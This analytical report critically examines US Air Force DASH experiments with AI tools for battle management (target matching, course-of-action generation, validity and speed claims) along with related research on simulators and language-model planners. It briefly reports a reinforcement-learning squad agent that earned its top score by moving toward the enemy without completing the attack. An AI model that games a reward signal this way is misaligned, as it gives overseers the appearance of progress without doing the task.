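Optimisation and language models usually plan for the current situation, but the enemy may respond to the plan. Suppose jamming the truck protects the tankers nine times in ten if the truck stays put and four times in ten if it moves. Rerouting the tankers works seven times in ten either way. If there is an 80% chance that the truck stays, jamming is better because it works eight times in ten overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8).

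But an enemy who expects jamming will move the truck, and then moving the tankers is better. In this example, jamming is the right choice only if the truck stays more than 60% of the time. Game theory studies choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on the other's. A cautious planner might choose the option with the best worst case, which here is moving the tankers. Park and colleagues describe wargames that test friendly plans against the enemy's most likely course of action. Such a wargame would favour jamming here because it would not test the plan against an enemy who moves the truck.

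Real plans have too many possible moves to list in a table, so researchers use simulators. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that connects the map software soldiers already use to a combat simulator. The prototype can replay a leader's own plan, which worked for a single squad following a set route. It can also search for a plan by reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with random actions, receives points for the results and gradually favours actions that earn more.

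The scenario was an attack by a squad of about ten soldiers on an enemy squad of similar size, in a digital copy of a training village in California. The program received 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, and smaller rewards for individual kills and for moving closer to the enemy. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. If victory is 500 steps away, its 5 points are worth only about 0.03. This helps to explain why designers add small rewards for progress, such as the 0.002 points Corbett gave for each decision that took the squad closer.

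Corbett trained five variants on a single desktop computer. Each took 155 to 229 minutes, within his limit of six hours, but none achieved a successful attack. The variant with the highest average score, 8.66 points, killed nobody. Only kills and moving closer earned points, so its squad must have earned its points by moving closer. The only variant that killed anyone averaged one kill and half a friendly loss per run. It scored 2.04, partly because Corbett had switched off some of its rewards.

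Corbett thinks the program settled too early on routes that were better than nearby alternatives but poor overall. He proposes starting training from the leader's own plan and letting the program improve it, giving more weight to actions that scored higher than expected. He has not tested this approach, which would require a person to make a plan first. A battle manager facing a truck that may leave in twenty minutes could not wait hours for the program to improve that plan. Training in advance would avoid the wait, but programs trained this way often perform badly with new platforms, weapons or deployments.

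Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China make that last criticism in *IFPV*, which combines several methods. They note that language models are not naturally suited to precise numbers and geometry, and may order units to make impossible manoeuvres or fire ammunition the units do not have. In their system, separate language-model agents explore routes, assess the situation and coordinate the plan, and a set of rules checks the hard constraints. The system then runs the plan in a simulator against an opponent that predicts where the important units will move and directs its fire accordingly.

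In simulation, mission success was 19.4% higher and cost 41.7% lower than when a language model wrote the whole plan in one step. The predicting opponent was also a harder test than a conventional rule-based one, suppressing the planned forces 31.8% more. These figures compare only software, and do not show how the plans would compare with those of human planners or perform against a human enemy. A simulated opponent can use only the tactics that its designers or training gave it.

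### Explaining the ranking

A battle manager who receives ranked plans needs to know why one came first. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), largely from the Army Research Laboratory, warn that people who cannot see how a system works may trust it too much or too little. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a plan for the Brazilian armed forces, would require every recommendation to include a justification that the commander can trace to the underlying data.

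How easily software can explain a plan depends on the method. An optimiser can show that A escorts the jammer because it is 6 minutes away and B is 20. A simulator can replay the moment the escort ran out of fuel. Park and colleagues want the display to show the phase in which each plan gains or loses its advantage. A language model can write the most readable explanation, but its text may not match how it arrived at the plan. Developers can reduce this problem by having the optimiser or simulator rank the plans and using the language model only to describe the results, with the figures copied directly from the calculation.

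## Choosing what to act on and with what

The first two DASH sprints covered the early steps of a plan, deciding which objects call for action and finding forces that could carry it out. The Air Force published one set of results for the first sprint, but its officers gave several conflicting sets of figures for the second.

### Recognising what calls for action

In the first sprint, the software had to "perceive actionable entities", which means checking each object on the battlefield for actions that are possible, permissible and desirable. For example, a radar might pick up an unidentified aircraft flying towards friendly tankers. The possible actions are to shoot it down, send a fighter to inspect it, or turn the tankers away. If the rules of engagement forbid firing at an unidentified aircraft, shooting is not permissible. Turning the tankers away is permissible but undesirable, because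 other aircraft are waiting for their fuel. The best recommendation is therefore to send a fighter to inspect the aircraft by a set deadline, such as before it comes within 80 kilometres of the tankers.

An Air Force official quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* explained the model's name with the example of turning "a tank into a non-tank". In the tanker example, an unidentified aircraft becomes an identified one. According to the official, the object being changed can be friendly, enemy, neutral or unidentified, or even an event or a relationship. A battle manager therefore has far more to examine than a list of targets.

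The organisers let the five software teams choose their own formats and interfaces, so the tools differed. But Cannon reported one set of figures for all of them in Henley's release, without saying whether these were averages or the best team's results.

### What the first sprint found

The Air Force calls the problems in its scenarios "dilemmas". Cannon's four results do not all compare the same things:

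| Result | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Average decision time fell seven-fold | People with software against people alone |
| More than twice as many dilemmas answered | Software alone against people alone |
| Three times as many valid solutions | Software alone against people alone |
| Errors "on par with human error" | Software alone against people alone |

The software answered more than twice as many dilemmas as people alone, so if the baseline and later runs contained about the same number, people alone answered fewer than half. The software produced three times as many solutions in total, but less than one and a half times as many for each dilemma answered. Its main advantage was that it answered more dilemmas, which accounts for most of the extra solutions.

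This makes the seven-fold figure harder to interpret. If the unaided crews answered fewer than half of the dilemmas, their average time covers only the ones they reached. The real gain would be more than seven-fold if they skipped the hard dilemmas, which would shorten their average, and smaller if they got stuck on hard ones while easy ones went by.

Cannon also gave no times in minutes or seconds. Cutting a decision from seven minutes to one or from 70 seconds to 10 makes it seven times faster either way. But a fighter flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 90 kilometres in the six minutes saved in the first case, and 15 kilometres in the one minute saved in the second.

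Cannon's phrase "on par with human error" could refer to the rate or the number of errors. Suppose a crew answers 10 dilemmas and gets one wrong, while the software answers 25. The software would get two or three wrong at the same error rate, but only one wrong if the number of errors were the same, which would make it considerably more accurate than the crew. Cannon also said the sprint showed that machine support improved the quality of decisions, but an equal error rate would mean more decisions of the same quality.

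Breaking Defense reported that the tools doubled the number of dilemmas "humans were able to address", but Cannon credited the software with the answers. The difference matters because nobody has said how many of the software's answers a battle manager read, let alone acted on. The article also describes the Transformational Model as an AI, although it is a human-written breakdown of decisions.

Battle managers' opinions of the tools are known only through remarks. Henley mentions "anecdotal evidence" that the tools helped them process information and feel more confident, and adds that the tools needed little training. Frost, the Air Force research psychologist, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* that the tools are "not perfect", but that operators at the 2025 sprints found them better than their current methods and wanted them the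 next day. This enthusiasm is a good reason to continue the work, but people who have spent two weeks helping to shape a tool are likely to judge it favorably.

### Matching effectors

The second sprint started from problems that had already been identified. Schultz described the scenario to DefenseScoop as a generic contest between red (enemy) and blue (friendly) forces, in which blue aircraft fly to the red side, drop a bomb or shoot something down and "get out of town". This is hard for a battle manager because each choice of weapon involves dozens of variables and, according to Mohan, the manager has to find supporting aircraft and data links at the same time.

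Carranza said that when a tasking appeared on the battle manager's system, the vendor's software copied it and produced a ranked list of the effectors in the area that could do the job. The software often gave reasons for the ranking, which made battle managers more confident in their choices. He described the arrangement as a pooling of "both of our knowledge and brains". Without the software, the whole process had taken him and his colleagues about ten minutes.

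Mucheberger, who had admitted to thinking first of the RC-135, sees the point of the task as "generating effectors that you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". Zall told DefenseScoop that he similarly wants software working "behind the glass" to offer options that counteract human biases.

Whether software corrects habitual choices depends on how its developers built it. An optimiser that searches every available effector is not biased towards familiar ones, but a program trained on past choices may learn the same habits. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. For example, a model trained on years of requests for the RC-135 would probably recommend that aircraft.

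The Air Force had studied this decision before, in a "match effectors" experiment in December 2023. *US, allies and partners integrate for dynamic targeting kill-chain automation experiments* (Henley, 2024) describes how Japanese, German, French and New Zealand personnel took part alongside students from the US Air Force Weapons School. One group used one software system and a control group used another. The organisers compared the speed and quality of the decisions and the participants' confidence in them, but Henley does not report the results. Because each group used only one system, practice on one could not affect performance on the other, as it could have in the 2025 sprints. However, both groups had software, so the experiment could not show how people perform without it.

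### Figures that do not fit together

The Department of War announced that in the second sprint, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Ohlund gave DefenseScoop the same quantities but said the recommendations came "sixteen-fold faster".

Claude, the Space Force general on the cross-functional team, gave other numbers at a conference in September 2025. According to Breaking Defense and The War Zone, he said that operators took 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reported him as saying that a machine produced a single course of action in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a human.

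| Who gave the figure | People alone | Software alone | Ratio, stated or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official announcement | Not given | Under 10 seconds | Not given |
| Ohlund | Not given | Not given | 16 times faster |
| Official announcement and Ohlund | Not given | Not given | 30 times as many options |
| Official announcement and Ohlund | Not given | Over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour (each of two vendors) | Not given |
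| Claude, in two accounts | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan |
| Claude, in a third account | 16 minutes | 1 plan in 10 seconds | 96 times faster |
| Carranza | About 10 minutes | Not given | "Much faster" with the tools |

By Claude's figures, the software finished in 8 seconds and the crew in 16 minutes, so the software was 120 times as fast. It also produced 10 plans to the crew's 3, or about 3.3 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 400 in Breaking Defense's article. That larger ratio is appropriate if every additional plan is worth as much as the first. A commander who needs one good plan for one target would care more about the 120, or about how long the crew took to reach its first workable plan, which Claude did not mention.

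Neither ratio fits "sixteen-fold". If the software took under ten seconds and was 16 times faster than people, the people took less than two minutes and 40 seconds. Carranza remembers people taking ten minutes, and Claude said sixteen minutes.

The sixteen-fold figure would follow from Claude's baseline if a crew with the software needed one minute, with eight seconds for the list and the rest for choosing from it. The figure would then measure how much faster people work with the software, which would be more useful than any of the other figures. But this is a guess, because Ohlund was describing how fast "the machines made recommendations". Somebody may also have turned "sixteen minutes" into "sixteen-fold".

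The quantities also conflict. Three plans in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, while two of the vendors produced more than 6,000 options an hour, over 500 times as many. For 6,000 to be only 30 times the human total, people would have had to produce 200 options in the hour, which would take about 18 crews working at the pace Claude described.

The thirty-fold figure might be an average over all seven software teams, some of which presumably produced far fewer options than the top two. That would require people to have produced at least 57 options in the hour, because the software teams would have averaged over 1,700 even if the other five had produced nothing. Even that minimum average is about 150 times the output of Claude's crew.

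Some of the confusion probably comes from what the officials counted. Claude spoke of courses of action, although building those was the third sprint's task. A course of action that needs a bomber, a jammer and a reconnaissance aircraft could count as one plan or as three matched effectors. The officials may also have been describing different teams or runs, and Claude was giving reporters rounded figures. Nobody outside the Air Force can tell which comparison each ratio describes without knowing how many crews took part, how many problems they faced and what counted as an option.

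By all the figures, crews took minutes to do what software did in seconds. Given Carranza's ten minutes for crews and the official ten seconds for the software, the software was at least 60 times faster at producing a list. A reasonable range for that step alone is 60 to 120 times faster, not counting the time a battle manager needs to check the list and choose from it.

### Errors that look reasonable

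The Department of War described the software's accuracy in the second sprint as on par with human performance, but Claude said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and its errors were subtle.

He told The War Zone, as an example, that the software had proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a sensor finds its target by heat, which thick cloud can block. The weapon may be real, within range and well suited to the target, and the aircraft carrying it may be free, so a program that checked the plan against a list of available aircraft and weapons would not detect the problem.

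The software in Claude's example left out a condition. The War Zone's headline calls errors of this kind hallucinations, but the software invented nothing. Omissions need a different remedy, because giving a language model checked facts about weapons does not help if the software does not account for the weather when it chooses between them. Ware makes the general point in Air & Space Forces Magazine that hallucination occurs only in generative AI, which produces text or images, while all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias.

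Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which he said did not leave enough time for "checks and balances". He added that programmers building a system for real operations would get longer. That explanation seems fair, if incomplete. The sprint shows what a few people could build in two weeks in mid-2025, which is a poor guide to what a full development programme could produce now.

The official claim and Claude's remarks can both be true, because people's plans have errors too. The claim that software matches people means little without the human error rate, which the Air Force has not published for the second sprint. That rate could be high, since evaluators in the third sprint judged only 48% of the human plans valid on a different task, according to Henley.

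About 70% of one vendor's recommendations in the second sprint were valid, which is the closest figure to an error rate for that sprint. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the share to more than 90%. If so, one fault caused more than two thirds of the invalid recommendations.

One correction can remove a whole class of errors, which is encouraging for the developers but less so for a battle manager using the software before anybody finds the fault. A tired person makes scattered mistakes, whereas a program that doesn't account for cloud will make the same mistake for every cloudy target. The figure of more than 90% is an estimate. Ohlund said the fix "would have" had this effect, and none of the officials describes running the corrected software on new problems. The vendor presumably found the fault by studying the software's wrong answers,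 so the estimate applies to problems the vendor had already seen, and a different battle might reveal other faults.

Cropsey, who buys the Air Force's command and control systems, thinks narrow tasks offer some protection. He told the conference that when the use is restricted, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like and can check it. Matching a weapon to a target is about the narrowest task in battle management, and an experienced battle manager would probably notice if the software suggested firing an infrared weapon through cloud. But the same person may have no such intuition about a Navy destroyer or a cyber tool, and Mucheberger sees suggesting such unfamiliar options as the software's main purpose.

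### Why the number of options says little

The Air Force continues to present a larger number of options as one of the main gains. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that a follow-on experiment in May 2026 supported the potential of human-machine teaming to expand "the volume of viable options available to commanders".

Developers can make that volume almost as large as they like. More than 6,000 solutions for 20 problems is over 300 per problem. Software could reach 300 by combining five aircraft, four weapons and fifteen possible start times, one minute apart (5 × 4 × 15 = 300). Using half-minute steps would double the count to 600 without giving the commander any new ideas to consider. The vendors may have counted more sensibly, but the Air Force has not said what makes two options different.

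Generating many options also adds little to the chance that at least one will work. If each option has a 70% chance of being valid, as with the one vendor, and errors are independent, the chance that all three options on a short list are bad is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A crew with three options would therefore have at least one valid option 97.3% of the time, and three hundred options could raise that by less than three percentage points.

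In practice, errors are not independent. If the software ignores cloud, all of its infrared options will fail together on a cloudy day, and a list of 300 is no safer than a list of one. More options add protection only if they have different weaknesses, as infrared and radar-guided weapons do.

The argument for long lists is stronger when a commander has many targets. Ohlund said in the official announcement that the software's output lets commanders carry out several kill chains at the same time. Suppose a jamming aircraft is the best match for both the missile truck and a second radar, but only one jammer is free. If each list contains only the jammer, the commander can't deal with both targets. If the truck's list also includes a cyber tool, the commander can use that on the truck and send the jammer to the second radar. Another 298 start times for the jammer would not solve this problem,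 because the commander needs a second kind of effector. A list with alternatives is also useful if the enemy shoots down the first choice.

The cross-functional team had a better measure a year earlier, at the September 2024 sprint, when it considered each solution's completeness along with its speed and correctness. In the U.S. Air Force release, Cannon said completeness meant whether the machine had taken into account all the possible effectors and choices, because "we don't want the machine to ignore good options".

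To measure completeness, someone has to know the good options. Suppose experts with plenty of time find eight good ways to deal with the truck. A crew proposes three options, all among the eight, and so finds 37.5% of them. Software proposes 300 options, including five of the eight, and so finds 62.5%. By this measure the software does better, but by much less than the hundredfold difference in the number of options. Another program that proposes 300 variations on two of the eight finds only 25% and does worse than the crew.

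The order of the list also matters, since a battle manager with 300 options will read only the top few. Ohlund said the tools in the second sprint could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A simple test would be to record how often the experts' preferred option appeared among the first three. The Air Force has not released that figure or a completeness score for the second sprint.

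## Building a complete course of action

The third DASH sprint, in September 2025, covered the step after matching, in which software builds the rest of the plan around the chosen effector. Six companies and a team from ShOC-N wrote tools for it. This was the first sprint for which the Air Force claimed that software made fewer errors than people, as well as working faster.

### What the problems required

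The software builds such a plan for each match on the ranked list in turn, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. In Henley's release on the third sprint, Ohlund says the plans accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, routes and force packaging (choosing which units operate together).

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes four of the problems. Two were standard Air Force work: planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. The other two, which were more obscure, were gathering intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

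The parts of a plan depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the drifting vessel moves at 4 kilometres an hour towards an enemy coast and will come within range of anti-ship missiles after 30 kilometres, or seven and a half hours. A tug needs ten hours to reach it, by which time the ship is 10 kilometres inside missile range. Towing it clear takes another hour. The plan therefore needs fighters overhead for 11 hours and an aircraft to jam the missiles' radar for the last three and a half.

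Each pair of fighters can stay in the air for four hours. Flying out and back takes two, and the crews keep half an hour in reserve, which leaves an hour and a half on watch. Covering 11 hours that way takes eight pairs. If a tanker refuels each pair once, adding two and a half hours to its time on watch, three pairs are enough. But the tanker needs a safe place to fly, and those six fighters can't do anything else in the meantime.

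Before the sprint, Ohlund said he wanted the software to "help illuminate risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss", as The War Zone reported. In this example, the opportunity loss would be whatever the fighters and the tanker could have done elsewhere. The Air Force has not reported whether the tools showed commanders such losses.

### Under a minute, or 90% faster

Henley gives these results:

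| | Time | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software alone | Under one minute, and "up to 90% faster" | 97% for the best tool |

The two figures for the software's speed are inconsistent. A saving of "up to 90%" on 19 minutes would leave at least 1.9 minutes, but software that finishes in under a minute saves more than 94.7% of the time (18 ÷ 19).

The 90% figure may include the time a person took to read the software's plans and choose one. If the software needed less than a minute and the person needed about another minute, the total would be roughly 1.9 minutes. That would be a result for people working with the software, which is the most useful kind, but Ohlund applied the figure to "machine-generated recommendations". The 90% might also come from problems that people solved more quickly than usual, such as one that took a crew ten minutes and the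 software one minute. Or Ohlund may have been rounding.

The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since the software saves at least 17 minutes on this step by either figure. It is less clear whether people in the third sprint took 19 minutes to produce a set of plans or a single plan. In the second sprint, by Claude's account, people produced three plans in 16 minutes. If the 19 minutes also covers a set, each plan took much less time than that. If it covers one plan, a crew could finish only three in an hour.

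Invalid plans also waste time. If each attempt takes 19 minutes and has a 48% chance of being valid, a crew needs about 40 minutes on average to produce a valid plan (19 ÷ 0.48). The best tool, which takes a minute per plan and produces valid plans 97% of the time, would need only a few seconds more than a minute. Both estimates assume that somebody can tell immediately whether a plan is valid, which is a separate problem.

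### How half the human plans could fail

Only 48% of the trained operators' plans were valid, but a complete plan has many parts, and one mistake can ruin it. In the example of the drifting ship, a planner who forgot the drift and compared the missiles' range with the ship's present position would see no need for a jammer. The plan would then fail even if the fighters, the tanker and the tug were all correct.

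If a plan has ten details that must all be right, a crew that gets each one right 93% of the time would get all ten right 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). A planner who makes about one mistake in every 14 details would therefore match the human score. To reach 97%, the software would have to get each detail right 99.7% of the time, or make about one mistake in 330.

Real plans don't divide into such separate parts, and one error often causes another. But the example suggests that the gap may come from how well people and software keep track of many small facts, which is weak evidence about their military judgement.

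Scoring plans only as valid or invalid also doesn't show how serious a fault is. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager from an airborne radar squadron, said in Henley's release that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The Air Force has not explained how the evaluators separated valid plans from invalid ones. If they counted plans like these as valid, the 97% score includes plans that still need work. If they didn't, Nguyen was probably describing a weaker tool than the one that scored 97%.

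### Ohlund's reservations

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be cautious about the comparison, some stronger than others. Most concern conditions that made the task harder for people.

The organisers deliberately chose problems that most of the operators had not trained for. The operators' experience was mainly in air operations, and Ohlund gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved land, sea, space and cyber operations. An overall score can hide large differences between familiar and unfamiliar problems. If half the problems were familiar and people produced valid plans for 80% of those but only 16% of the rest, their overall score would be 48%. In that case the software would still be ahead on an ordinary airstrike, but by 17 points rather than the 49 the published scores suggest. The Air Force has not published scores for each kind of problem.

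Ohlund's defence of the choice is reasonable. In Henley's account, he says of a later experiment that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber effect but, like any good staff officer, is still expected to prepare the options for a general. Wars also bring problems that nobody trained for, and a test with only familiar problems would overstate human performance. However, the U.S. Air Force said in 2024 that many people were then involved in generating courses of action. A commander investigating an odd electromagnetic signal would normally want an electronic warfare specialist involved, so a crew without one may not represent current practice well.

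One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. How much that matters depends on how many people took part. If a fifth of the human plans came from people with similarly little experience and all of those plans failed, the rest of the group would have scored 60%. Ohlund also told SIGNAL Media that the operators included senior people, and real crews have junior members too. Inexperience would be the weakest reason to discount the result, because a tool that makes up for it is useful.

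The approximate, unclassified data probably harmed the comparison more. The organisers used it because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. An experienced operator may know by heart how far a certain missile flies, but the evaluators were presumably judging plans by the approximate figures, so that knowledge could be a handicap that the software did not have. The unpredictability of war does not justify this handicap, because in a real operation the operator's memory would be right and would save time.

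Everyone started from the same briefing of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would defeat a given target. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget". Reliable recall is an advantage of software, but it may have little to do with planning. Giving operators a well-organised, searchable table might have reduced the difference. To find out, the Air Force would need a third group of people who had the searchable data but no planning software.

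Breaking Defense notes in the software's favour that the material was new to it too, and that it received the same documents as the people. But the company whose tool scored 97% had prepared its data thoroughly. According to Ohlund, it "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form that its software could use. Normalising data means putting it into one consistent format, so that, for example, every range is in kilometres and every aircraft has only one name. The company's programmers had therefore removed much of the difficulty before timing began.

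The time of under a minute doesn't include that preparation, just as the 19 minutes doesn't include the time people spent reading. Whether this matters depends on how often the data changes. If the company spent 40 hours on preparation, which is a guess, and the software then solved 20 problems, that is two hours per problem. Over 2,000 problems, it is little more than a minute each. A force whose bases, aircraft and weapons stocks change every day would have to repeat some of the work constantly or automate it with software. The other tools might also have scored better if the Air Force had supplied clean data to all the companies.

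Finally, the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress. Ohlund wanted them to feel that they had "to make a decision right now". This seems the easiest condition to justify, because battle managers work under pressure and software that performs steadily when people are tired is valuable. But an enemy can also put the software under strain by jamming its data links, feeding it false reports or destroying the sensors it depends on. The Air Force has not described any run in the third sprint that damaged the software's data in these ways.

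These conditions probably lowered the human score and raised the best tool's score. But to explain the whole 49-point gap, they would have to account for nearly all of the 52 points by which people fell short of a perfect score, which seems unlikely. The best tool was probably better than these operators at these problems, though its lead would probably be smaller with real data, familiar tasks and specialists present.

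### The number of plans and the number of tools

The Air Force has not said how many plans the evaluators scored. If each percentage is the share of plans that passed, rounded to a whole number, the 48% score required at least 21 plans (10 out of 21 is 47.6%) and the 97% score at least 29 (28 out of 29 is 96.6%). The real numbers could be far higher.

If the numbers were close to those minimums, chance could have moved the scores a good deal. Suppose people wrote 25 plans and 12 were valid, or 48%. The 95% interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit this result reasonably well, would be about 30% to 67%. With 48 valid plans out of 100, it would be about 38% to 58%.

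Even those ranges may be too narrow, because they treat each plan as an independent trial. A crew that misreads the commander's intent may fail on all its plans. If five crews wrote five plans each, and each crew's plans tended to succeed or fail together, the 25 plans might contain only as much information as a dozen independent ones. The interval would then run from roughly a quarter to nearly three quarters.

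But a small sample cannot explain the whole gap. If the best tool produced 29 valid plans out of 30, its confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%, which is still above the range for people.

The bigger statistical problem is that the Air Force published only the best tool's score. When several tools take the same test, the highest score usually overstates how good the winner is, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. If six tools each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, a typical tool would get 16 right, but luck would give some tools 14 and others 18. The highest of the six scores would average about 91%, and there would be a 35% chance that at least one tool got 19 or 20 right. On a second test with new problems, the winner would average 80%.

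By the same calculation, if six tools each produced 30 plans and all were truly 80% valid, the top score would reach 97% by luck only about 6% of the time. If all were truly 90% valid, it would do so about 70% of the time. A score of 97% is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 90%, but much less so with 80%. The calculation uses Breaking Defense's count of six tools. Adding ShOC-N's own entry would make a lucky 97% slightly more likely.

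Picking the best crew would inflate the human score in the same way. If five equally good crews each wrote five plans, and each plan had a 48% chance of success, the best crew would score about 73% on average. The published 48% appears to cover all the crews, so the Air Force has compared the best of several tools with the average of several crews.

The Air Force has good reason to focus on the best tool, since it can buy that one and ignore the rest, whereas it cannot staff every control centre with its best crew. But it still needs an accurate estimate of how well that tool performs, which a second test on new problems would provide.

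### What "no hallucinations" means

Ohlund said his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in the third sprint, and he took this as evidence that the tools were effective. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant AI outputs. By that definition the claim can't be right, because 3% of the best tool's plans were invalid. Ohlund must have meant something narrower, probably that the software did not invent aircraft, weapons or facts.

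In that narrower sense the result is plausible. The developers designed their tools to avoid hallucinations, and the organisers monitored the outputs. The software worked from a fixed set of documents, which usually reduces hallucinations. But the Air Force has not said how many of the tools used language models. An optimiser that picks aircraft from a list cannot invent one, so if most of the tools were optimisers like this, their clean record is weak evidence about language models. Ohlund remained cautious about models whose training may not have covered military jargon and acronyms.

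The value of the finding also depends on how many plans people checked. When checkers find no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of plans checked. If they examined 60 plans closely, hallucinations could still occur in up to 5% of plans. With 300 plans, the limit would be 1%. If the checkers had time only to skim, they could easily miss an invented fuel figure.

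A sprint with no hallucinations could still have contained many omissions, such as the failure to account for cloud when recommending an infrared weapon in the second sprint. Staff added the weather by hand in the third sprint, so a plan that ignored cloud may not have counted as wrong.

### The scores the Air Force has not published

The Air Force Research Laboratory's request for proposals for the third sprint, reproduced on the government contract listing site BidNet Direct, repeated the first sprint's questions about the human-machine team's missed opportunities, speed, accuracy and confidence. The laboratory also planned to assess completeness and user experience. Nearly all of these measures assess people working with the software.

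As in the second sprint, the published scores are for people and software working separately, with no figure for missed opportunities. The Air Force has also not published:

- the validity and speed of people using the tools;
- the validity of the tools other than the best one, including ShOC-N's;
- the number of plans, problems and crews behind each percentage;
- any score for completeness.

The first of these matters most, because the Air Force does not intend to use the software alone. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use and that they were not meant to replace planners. Frost, the research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". That may well be true when a tool makes many errors that a person can correct. But a team using the best tool could raise the validity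 score by at most three percentage points, and an operator who rejected good plans or made them worse would lower it.

The US Army has made the kind of comparison that is missing here, with people on both sides. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas with two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels. One team planned a brigade's operations by the usual manual method, and the other used software, including a planning program called CADET. The experimenters worried that the software would make planning mechanical, but found no evidence that it did. They thought it might even encourage unconventional plans, since officers could explore more of them quickly. With only one team using each method, a difference between the teams could reflect the officers rather than the software.

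Eight companies took part in the September 2024 sprint, which covered the same subfunction. Cannon said its early results "certainly exceeded human ability" but that the data were not yet good enough for final assertions, according to the U.S. Air Force. The announcement of the 2025 results contains no figures from the 2024 sprint, so it does not show how much the software improved in a year.

A follow-on experiment in May 2026 combined software services from the first three sprints. Frost said that the volume and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week. She credited the developers' quick response to operators' comments, though the operators had also had a week of practice by then. Henley's account gives no validity scores for either week, so readers cannot tell whether the best tool from September would have reached 97% again on new problems.

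## Whether one faster step speeds up the whole decision

Generating courses of action is one of the thirteen battle management subfunctions. Ohlund called it "just one small portion of the larger apparatus" in his interview with SIGNAL Media. Software saved about 18 minutes on this step in the third sprint, but how much sooner a commander could give an order also depends on how long the other steps take.

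### One fast step in a slow process

Programmers have a formula for this problem, Amdahl's law, which works for any process whose steps follow one another. If a step takes a share p of the total time, and a tool makes that step s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If the original time is 1, the untouched steps still take 1 − p and the faster step takes p / s. The speed-up is the original time divided by the new time.

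Suppose that a crew needs 60 minutes (an invented figure) to get from a first report to an order, and that building the course of action takes 19 of those minutes, as it did for people in the third sprint. If software cuts the 19 minutes to one, p is 19/60, or about 0.32, and s is 19. The whole cycle then takes 42 minutes, so it is about 1.4 times faster (60 ÷ 42).

A faster tool would hardly improve on that. A tool that finished in ten seconds would bring the cycle to just over 41 minutes, and one that took no time would bring it to 41. At that point the Air Force would gain more by trimming two minutes from any other step than by speeding up the tool further.

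Nobody has published the share of total decision time spent generating courses of action. Breaking Defense describes generating them as one step out of 13. If all 13 took equal time, speeding up that step could save at most a thirteenth of the total. But the 13 subfunctions are kinds of decision rather than stages of equal length, and some, such as posturing and sustaining assets, probably don't come up for every target.

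The formula also assumes that the other steps stay the same, but faster planning may lengthen them. If a commander receives twelve plans instead of three and needs two minutes to read each, reading the nine extra plans takes 18 minutes, which is all the time that faster planning saved. In other cases, the steps overlap. If a jamming aircraft takes off at the first report and needs 40 minutes to arrive, finishing the plan 18 minutes earlier may not start the jamming any sooner.

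The gains grow when software covers several steps. The table below extends the same illustration. Its ten minutes for matching is roughly what Carranza remembered from the second sprint, but its 16 minutes for perceiving actionable entities is invented.

| Steps that software cuts to one minute each | New cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Generating courses of action (19 minutes) | 42 minutes | 1.4 times |
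| The same, plus matching effectors (10 minutes) | 33 minutes | 1.8 times |
| The same, plus perceiving actionable entities (16 minutes) | 18 minutes | 3.3 times |

This is a good argument for joining the tools together, but a chain of tools also passes on its mistakes.

### How errors carry forward

Suppose three tools work in sequence and each gives a valid output 90% of the time when its input is correct. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the final plan is valid 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Each tool would have to reach about 96.5% for the final plan to be valid 90% of the time.

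The 73% figure assumes that the three tools fail independently, which is a strong assumption. The chain would be 90% valid if the tools always failed on the same problems, and 70% valid if no two ever failed on the same problem. Tools with the same gap in their data, such as the missing weather, would tend to fail together. That would raise the overall score above 73%, but it would also make the tools unlikely to expose each other's mistakes.

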